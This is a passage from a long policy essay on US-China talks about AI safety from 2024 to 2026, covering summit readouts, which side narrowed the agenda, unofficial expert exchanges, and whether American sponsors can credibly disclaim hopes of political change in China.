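| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Protested US restrictions and pressure |
| Beijing, May 14, 2026 | Interviews only: guardrails, non-state actors | Formal announcement of a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 24–25, 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | The same, but with "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | AI under human control; nothing on military decisions |

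The US and Chinese accounts of the September summit match more closely than those of the other talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology, so officials had probably negotiated the text. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version omits this.

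### The record against the three predictions

Trump's administration has said much less about democracy abroad than Biden's, which organized international summits of democracies. If declared American hopes for political change in China were the main obstacle, Beijing should have become more forthcoming in 2025. But Beijing had no American offer to respond to for more than a year, and when one came, it agreed quickly and announced the result before Washington did. The results of 2026 are also somewhat broader than those of 2024, since they include the incident channel and, if Bessent is right, an understanding on military decisions beyond nuclear weapons. The agenda therefore broadened, as this view predicts, but the alarm over Mythos and the trade truce could each have had the same effect.

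Other details fit this view less well. Beijing joined the 2024 Geneva talks even though President Biden often described world politics as a contest between democracy and autocracy. Bessent's remark about "U.S. values" didn't deter it from talks in 2026 either.

A more basic problem is that this record can't show what Beijing would do if the sponsor of a dialogue said it hoped the talks would make China more liberal. No American official quoted in these accounts expressed that hope for the AI talks. Biden's officials spoke of managing competition, and Trump's have mostly spoken of hackers and terrorists. Washington's general language about democracy changed between the two administrations, but the stated purpose of the talks was never political.

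*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former American officials defended the talks as a source of insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". A Chinese security officer might well find that motive more worrying than a hope that China would become democratic. The New York meeting went ahead ten weeks later. The officials had left office, and governments generally assume that the other side gathers information at such meetings. Still, the episode suggests that Beijing will attend talks when it wants something from them, even if it has reason to suspect American motives.

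The view that Beijing always expects subversion correctly predicts the short agenda of the AI talks, but not Beijing's requests for wider contact elsewhere. After two and a half years, the two governments have an incident channel with no public rules, a few statements about human control and a plan to compare tests. At the dinner where Bessent spoke, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and exchanges between people (Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), roughly "Bessent: US will focus on 'super intelligence' with China in Shenzhen"). Two days later, Liu Haixing, the head of the party's International Department, addressed a "political dialogue" in Beijing whose guests included representatives of American political parties (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026)).

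Defenders of this view could answer that a meeting in Beijing with a senior party official present is easy to supervise. That's a fair reply, but it implies that constant suspicion would lead to close supervision rather than a short agenda. Very little has been published about how the AI talks are supervised.

Shared danger and trade best explain the timing of the talks. American policy changed within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and the two governments then put their trade officials in charge of the AI dialogue. But neither factor explains everything. Trade relations were calmer for half a year after the October 2025 truce, yet no AI talks took place in that time, and the Geneva meeting took place two years before Mythos. There is also much better evidence of alarm in Washington than in Beijing, whose officials said little in public about why they agreed to talk.

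Export controls are a harder test of the idea that Beijing mainly fears containment. On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Xiao had asked Washington to avoid this kind of step. Three days after the new restrictions, Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety. The restrictions may have affected the promised November session, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

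This view is also harder to refute than the others, because almost any meeting can be linked afterwards to some danger or change in trade relations. If Beijing had refused to talk after Mythos while the truce held, that would have been strong evidence against it.

### Which side kept the agenda short

A subject gets onto the agenda only if both governments accept it, so reassuring Beijing about American motives will not bring back a subject that Washington has already ruled out.

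| Subject | Who has wanted it | Who stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | China, at Geneva | The US |
| Access to the strongest American models | A Chinese think tank | Anthropic and the US |
| A leading role for the United Nations | China | The US |
| Agreed constraints on AI development | Some former US officials | Trump is reluctant; China's position is unclear |
| Inspection of model weights, code and training data | Experts who want to verify promises | Probably China, for fear of spying |
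| Incident warnings | Both | Neither |
| Comparing tests before release | The US; Chinese experts agree | Nobody openly |

On this record, Washington has kept more subjects out of the talks than Beijing has. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite an analyst who calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

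Americans outside government also recommend a short agenda, for reasons that don't depend on Beijing's fear of subversion. Singer wants the talks "narrowly scoped" around extreme risks and rejects any deal that trades chips for safety. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to exchange methods without negotiating. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who would accept modest constraints on both countries' AI but would also limit the talks to safety and leave out export controls.

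The comparison is probably biased, however. American officials give interviews and explain their refusals, while Chinese officials rarely do, so American reluctance is easier to find. The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI at Geneva, but the published results of 2026 omit it without explanation. Trump's officials may not have cared about it, or they may have dropped it because they knew Beijing would refuse. In the second case, Beijing would have narrowed the talks for political reasons without having to say anything.

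Asia Society blames weak institutions on both sides more than what either government wants. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing advanced models but has no power over their release. The White House removed the center's new head in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. In Beijing, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none specializes in judging the dangers of the most advanced models. A network of Chinese AI safety institutions formed in February 2025, but the network itself doesn't test models.

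This would explain why the presidents could agree on an incident channel before their governments had arranged any joint testing. Officials can start a warning line with little more than contact details and people on duty, but to compare tests they need agencies that know how to test and are allowed to discuss the results.

On the Chinese side, institutional weakness and political control are hard to separate. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the internet regulator, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. If the dialogue moves on to testing, his agency, which vets chatbots, will have a strong claim to take part. So far Beijing has sent He Lifeng, whose main concerns are trade and finance, though it may have chosen him simply as a counterpart for Bessent.

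### The experts who kept meeting

Unofficial exchanges continued throughout the gap in official talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI since October 2019. Their experts published a glossary in August 2024 that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and updated it in January 2026. Leading scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss AI systems that deceive people.

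The unofficial dialogues also covered subjects that Washington kept out of the official safety talks. Former officials, academics and business people met in Beijing in October 2025, the same week Trump and Xi agreed on their truce. Their discussions included semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

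Yaqi Li's prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that research cooperation "intensified" as official cooperation collapsed. Its examples are better evidence that research cooperation continued than that it grew. Of the five International Dialogues it lists, three took place by the end of 2024 and two afterwards. It also names some new activity, including a statement of research priorities that 88 people from 11 countries signed in Singapore in 2025, and a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026 where Chinese scholars and an American group compared rules for advanced AI. But Li doesn't count meetings or participants year by year. Li has also worked at Fudan and other institutes with an interest in such exchange.

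Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in some of these meetings, also calls them relatively active, but describes official American engagement as "largely frozen" until April 2026. The participants often talked past each other. The Chinese were mostly concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans worried about catastrophes and loss of control. Some Americans proposed building a shutdown switch into the most advanced models.

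Li says these exchanges survived partly because private foundations pay for many of them, so American experts could continue without their government's support. Chinese experts are less independent of their government. The safety network formed in 2025 includes two research bodies with direct government ties, and Tsinghua and Fudan are state universities. Beijing could have stopped the meetings by withholding permission to travel or to host foreigners, but it let them continue.

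In 2025, therefore, the limits on contact came mainly from the American side and mainly affected official talks. Beijing was letting approved experts discuss AI safety with Americans while the White House had little interest in such discussions. Chinese researchers may also feel constrained, but the lists of meetings wouldn't show it, because they name only people who attended. They leave out any engineer whose institute refused permission or who thought it unwise to ask.

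## Whether outsiders can credibly disclaim the aim of changing China

American leaders have repeatedly told Beijing that they don't want to change its political system. An American essay about democracy in China would do less harm to AI safety talks if Chinese leaders believed these assurances. Otherwise, reassuring Beijing, as Brundage and Werner advise, would require more than statements like these.

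### What Biden promised

According to China Daily, Biden gave Xi assurances at a virtual summit in November 2021. Beijing counts five of them: the United States does not seek a new Cold War, does not seek to change China's system, does not direct its alliances against China, does not support Taiwanese independence, and does not seek conflict.

His secretary of state publicly repeated the second of these assurances in *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China* (Blinken, 2022), saying, "We do not seek to transform China's political system." In the next sentence, he said that America's task was to prove that "the future belongs to those who believe in freedom". The following month, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the sentence about freedom among 21 American "falsehoods" in *Reality Check* (2022), without the preceding disclaimer. But elsewhere in the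 document, the ministry listed all five assurances and asked Washington to "reflect" them "in its action".

Governments publish their own accounts of summits, known as readouts. The table compares the Chinese ones and the foreign minister's explanations of them.

| Meeting | What the US president said about China's system | What the Chinese side asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Bali, November 2022 | Respects it and does not seek to change it | Neither side should try to change or subvert the other's system |
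| Lima, November 2024 | Does not seek to change it | No challenge to China's "path and system" |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing | Respect for each other's social systems, as a "bottom line" |
| Washington, September 2026 | Nothing | "Respect", which covers each country's choice of social system |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing | Concrete action to carry out what the presidents had agreed |

The American readouts omit Biden's assurances about China's system. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), Biden raised concerns in Bali about Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. According to the 2024 readout of the same title, he noted the importance of human rights in Lima. Biden very probably gave the assurances, since Blinken had said the same on the record. His staff may have seen little advantage in advertising them to American voters.

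In Lima, Xi named four red lines that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), he listed AI in the same remarks among the subjects on which the two countries needed to cooperate, so he evidently saw no conflict between the red lines and cooperation on AI. The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) dates the red lines to Bali and calls them the foundation of the relationship, but the Bali readout uses the phrase only for Taiwan. Biden had nine weeks left in office, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's Four Red Lines* argues that the message was really for Biden's successor.

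Beijing held Washington to Biden's assurances but did not treat them as reliable. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), Xi says he takes them "very seriously" and tells the United States to honor its commitments "with concrete action". Two years later he warned that trust would suffer if America "always says one thing but does another". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, interprets this as a warning to the incoming Trump team and probably also as frustration with Biden's. Both governments published seven agreed principles for their relationship, such as mutual respect and open lines of communication, but none of them mentions political systems.

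### The 2025 strategy and the Trump summits

The Trump administration wrote in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (December 2025) that the United States seeks good relations with other countries and will not impose "democratic or other social change" that is foreign to their history and customs. It also wrote that it had been a mistake to assume trade and investment would bring China into the "rules-based international order".

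The admission about trade may be better evidence of American intentions than Biden's assurances, because the White House was explaining a failure to Americans and had less reason to flatter Beijing. But the promise only rules out "imposing" change, and peaceful evolution works through education, trade and example, which impose nothing. A Chinese reader could also ask who decides which changes fit Chinese traditions, since Americans often cite Taiwan as proof that democracy fits them. And according to the strategy, rigid adherence to non-intervention "is not possible" for a country with so many interests.

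China's official reaction to the 2025 US National Security Strategy was mild. The Irish Times' *Beijing’s lack of criticism of latest US security strategy reflects warmer relations* (2025) reports that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman avoided criticizing the document directly. CNA's *Beijing Starts to Unpack the US National Security Strategy* (2025) cites one Chinese scholar who saw a turn from system-wide confrontation toward economic and technological competition. But according to Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy*, Chinese strategists broadly cautioned against taking Washington's new emphasis on the Western Hemisphere as a general easing of pressure on China.

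Beijing didn't treat the strategy as settling the matter either. CNN's Simone McCarthy reported that China's ambassador repeated the four red lines in November 2025, a month before the strategy came out. The embassy repeated them just before the May 2026 summit, according to Republic World's *‘Taiwan, Democracy…’*.

At that summit, Xi and Trump agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) defines the phrase in terms of cooperation, limited competition, manageable differences and peace. The definition does not cover political systems, but according to the ministry, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters afterwards that respect for each other's social systems was part of the "bottom line".

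In September the presidents added "respect, fairness and reciprocity" to the formula, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Wang again said respect includes respecting each country's choice of social system. Trump had agreed to the word "respect", but the Chinese accounts don't show him accepting Wang's definition.

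Trump's silence about China's system may not mean much. Xinhua reported him saying in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, so Beijing still publishes assurances when it gets them. He may never have offered one about China's system, or Beijing may not have thought it needed one from a president who seldom talks about Chinese democracy. Either way, Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue without a recorded promise from Trump about it. The two governments also agreed in Shenzhen to draft an action plan for their relationship, which could turn Wang's definition of respect into a written commitment.

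### Why such promises are hard to believe

Political scientists who study reassurance start from the fact that a hostile government can make the same friendly statement as a peaceful one. In a 1997 article on signaling in foreign policy, James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a statement believable. A leader can sink costs by paying for something at once, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the statement proves false. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), arguing that a state can reassure a rival with gestures that give up enough to deter an untrustworthy state from making them. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which would have been foolish if he were planning to attack.

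In the illustrative example, *p* is the probability Beijing assigns to its partner seeking subversion. Suppose that 80 percent of subverters and 90 percent of other partners would issue a disclaimer. If *p* starts at 0.3, a disclaimer lowers it only to about 0.28, and Beijing still chooses medium talks. Now suppose that 20 percent of subverters and 80 percent of other partners would accept a more demanding measure. A partner who accepts it lowers *p* from 0.3 to just under 0.1, and Beijing chooses wide talks. If *p* starts at 0.9, the same measure lowers it to 0.69, and the talks stay narrow. A second, independent measure of the same kind would lower it to 0.36, and Beijing would then choose medium talks.

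Biden gave up nothing when he made his assurances. They also did little to bind him later, since his own readouts left them out and American voters were unlikely to punish him for breaking a promise they hadn't heard. Blinken's public statement carried a little more risk at home, but he softened it in his next sentence.

A study by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), based on interviews with 33 former officials, found that Biden's team accepted the Communist Party as a permanent feature of world politics, whereas Dulles had called it a passing one. But the study concludes that Biden's early emphasis on a contest between democratic and authoritarian systems hindered the diplomacy needed to reassure Beijing. Since the interviews were with Americans, they are better evidence of what Washington meant than of what Beijing believed.

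A successor can also drop the promise. Each administration writes its own security strategy, and a commentator in The Washington Times (2025) notes that the next president may have different priorities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *First MAGA National Security Strategy* warns that Trump's document isn't a good guide even to US policy over the next three years. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, argues that personal understandings between the two leaders will be only as effective as each man's political strength at home. The two governments also don't always agree on what those understandings were. Mulrenan (2026), in *US presidency*, notes that after the May summit each side referred to agreements that the other had not immediately confirmed.

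A president also can speak only for part of the country. On May 13, 2026, the day before Trump met Xi, both houses of Congress passed resolutions urging Trump to raise the cases of five political prisoners (Fang and Li 2026, *Trump, Xi Find Common Ground on Iran, White House Says*). Amodei could praise Chinese dissidents without asking the White House, and campaign groups often do. Chinese officials don't always distinguish such statements from the government's. In its 2022 rebuttal, the Chinese Foreign Ministry cited a Senate bill as evidence of American hostility to the party. The bill proposed $300 million a year to counter the party's "malign influence" and also included support for civil society and independent media.

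The Soviet Union once made the United States a promise of this kind. When Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government in November 1933, its foreign commissar, Maxim Litvinov, pledged in writing that Moscow would not interfere in American affairs or host groups that aimed to overthrow the American order. In 1935 American communists attended a congress of the Communist International in Moscow. Washington protested, and the Soviet government replied that it was not responsible for the International. Few Americans believed this. Chinese officials who are used to a party that directs the legislature might find it just as hard to believe an American president who disowned a congressional resolution, even though the president would be telling the truth.

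### What could carry more weight

Since Beijing can't observe motives, the most useful measures either are harder on a subverter than on an honest partner or limit the damage a subverter could do. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington could, on its own, pay to fix security flaws in widely used open-source software. Anyone can inspect the repaired code, and Chinese users would benefit too. This would be a good sign that the United States cares about shared safety, but it would reveal little about its political aims, because a government can fix software and fund dissidents at the same time.

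A written limit on scope would list the subjects a dialogue could cover and exclude each country's form of government. It might also bar participants from using the meetings to recruit for other programs. Beijing could easily check compliance during the talks, since its delegates would see every agenda and hear every session, but they couldn't follow private friendships afterwards.

The limit's main advantage is that it doesn't require Beijing to trust anyone. In the earlier example, a subverter could do damage of 10 through medium talks. If a written limit halved that damage without reducing the benefits, Beijing would choose medium talks even at *p* = 0.9, because they would be worth 2.5 to it, compared with 2.2 for narrow talks. The drawbacks are that Americans would give up any chance to raise surveillance or censorship in that forum, and both governments would have to renegotiate when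 a new danger appeared. AI systems that manipulate public opinion would be a difficult case, because they are a safety problem that also raises the question of who may influence Chinese opinion. The limit is believable because sponsors who hoped the talks would spill over into politics would have to give up that hope to sign it.

**A jointly set agenda** would let each side propose items and veto the other's. Beijing wouldn't need to verify anything, because no item could be discussed without its consent. Talks would be slower, and critics in Congress would attack China's veto over awkward subjects. Beijing would also have to say what it wants, and Xiao Qian has admitted that it had not published its own agenda. A veto protects against surprises, but not against the slow change in people's outlook that the party associates with peaceful evolution, which could happen during an approved discussion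 of test methods.

**Reciprocal disclosure** would require institutes on both sides to publish their funders, their participants' government ties, and who receives reports of the meetings. American private foundations already list their grants in public tax filings, so Beijing could check the declarations against them. But most American charities can keep their donors' names private, and some donors would rather stop giving than be named. Disclosure would have to cover intelligence agencies as well, since former American officials have openly defended the AI talks as a source of insight into China's weaknesses. Neither side could prove that it had no secret ties. Disclosure would also be harder for the Chinese side, because Chinese law requires state bodies to report security information, and the host of the Soros fund turned out to be a front for state security. A published list could endanger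 Chinese researchers if the authorities later decided that taking foreign money had been a mistake.

Organizations could keep the staff and funding for AI safety work with China separate from programs to promote democracy there, perhaps with a waiting period of a few years for anyone moving between them. Beijing could check much of this from staff pages, grant lists and career histories. It already sorts foreign groups this way. In December 2019, for instance, during the protests in Hong Kong, it announced sanctions on the National Endowment for Democracy, Human Rights Watch and three other American organizations.

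A large government could easily separate the two programs, but a small institute might have to choose between them. The institute would also lose some of its best China experts, many of whom know the country through work on law or human rights. Separation would screen out open advocates more effectively than spies. An intelligence agency that wanted access to Chinese engineers could set up an institute with no interest in democracy, so Chinese security officers would be right to remain cautious.

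### What disclaiming costs

Even if Beijing believed a disclaimer, it could weaken support for a firm China policy among Americans and allies. Many Americans support such a policy because they see a contest between freedom and dictatorship. In the Wilson Center's *Insights on US National Security Strategy*, the China specialist Anka Lee argues that the administration needs a "rallying cry" against Beijing's ideological ambitions, and that people across Asia and Europe do not share Beijing's vision. If Washington says that the nature of China's government is none of its business, allies may wonder why they should accept economic losses to oppose Beijing.

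Chinese analysts have already used this weakness. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Sees Opportunity in U.S. National Security Strategy* reports that they cite the strategy's treatment of Taiwan as evidence that Washington values the island as a strategic asset and not as a fellow democracy. A laboratory that disclaims political aims for one technical project would not have this effect. Such disclaimers mainly harm governments, because allies and voters take a government's words as statements of national purpose.

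Chinese reformers might feel abandoned by a sponsor that promised silence. A lawyer in prison may depend on foreign attention for better treatment, and such a sponsor couldn't help. However, foreign support can hurt reformers inside the system, as it hurt Zhao Ziyang and his aides when their enemies used Soros against them. A sponsor can hardly ask either group what it prefers, because answering honestly would be dangerous.

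A disclaimer can also lead to demands for stronger ones, as Chinese readouts on Taiwan show. In Bali, Beijing recorded Biden's statement that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence and asked him to act on it. In Lima, Xi wanted Washington to "unequivocally" oppose independence and to support peaceful reunification. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he urged Trump to adhere to the "correct position" of opposing it. Beijing probably wanted the stronger wording all along, so Biden's assurance may not have caused the demand, but it didn't satisfy Beijing either. The same could happen with promises about China's system. Beijing's red lines list democracy and human rights separately from path and system, so an American who promised not to seek political change would still offend Beijing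 by raising a prisoner's case.

Some listeners will also take a disclaimer as an admission. A commentary in China-US Focus took the Biden team's repeated statements as a sign that the team recognized its earlier strategy was ineffective, and predicted a shift to "system pressure". Lin Ke had similarly read Dulles's offer of law in place of force as a better disguise for an unchanged aim. An engineering institute with no political history might therefore do better not to raise the subject, since its Chinese partners may never have suspected it of such an aim and an unprompted denial would give them a reason to.

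### If a private hope comes out

Following advice to stay discreet is also risky when the sponsor really does hope for a freer China, because that hope is hard to keep secret. Sponsors have to explain their work to more than one audience. A director may tell Chinese partners that a project is about test methods, but tell a donor in a grant application that it will help open up Chinese society. The application could reach Beijing through a hacked mailbox, a former employee or a congressional inquiry.

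In the earlier example, 68 of 100 possible partners stay silent, and 12 of those are subverters. Suppose that all 12 privately hope for a liberal China, as do a tenth of the other 56. If a leak reveals that a silent partner has this hope, *p* rises to about 0.68, whereas an open declaration would have raised it only to 0.56. The exposed partner looks worse than one who was frank from the start because subverters have more reason than others to hide such a hope. Beijing would probably also trust other partners' silence less. Chinese colleagues who had told their superiors that the project was harmless might suffer most.

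A sponsor who hopes for a freer China doesn't need to make speeches about it. If the subject comes up, the sponsor can acknowledge the hope and explain that the project has a different purpose and that its written rules keep the two separate. A later leak would then reveal nothing new. Soros's openness about his aims similarly helped Bao Tong defend the China Fund. But Bao was answering to a party general secretary who wanted the fund to survive. A Chinese official today might have no such protector and might decide that the admission alone was reason enough to end the project.
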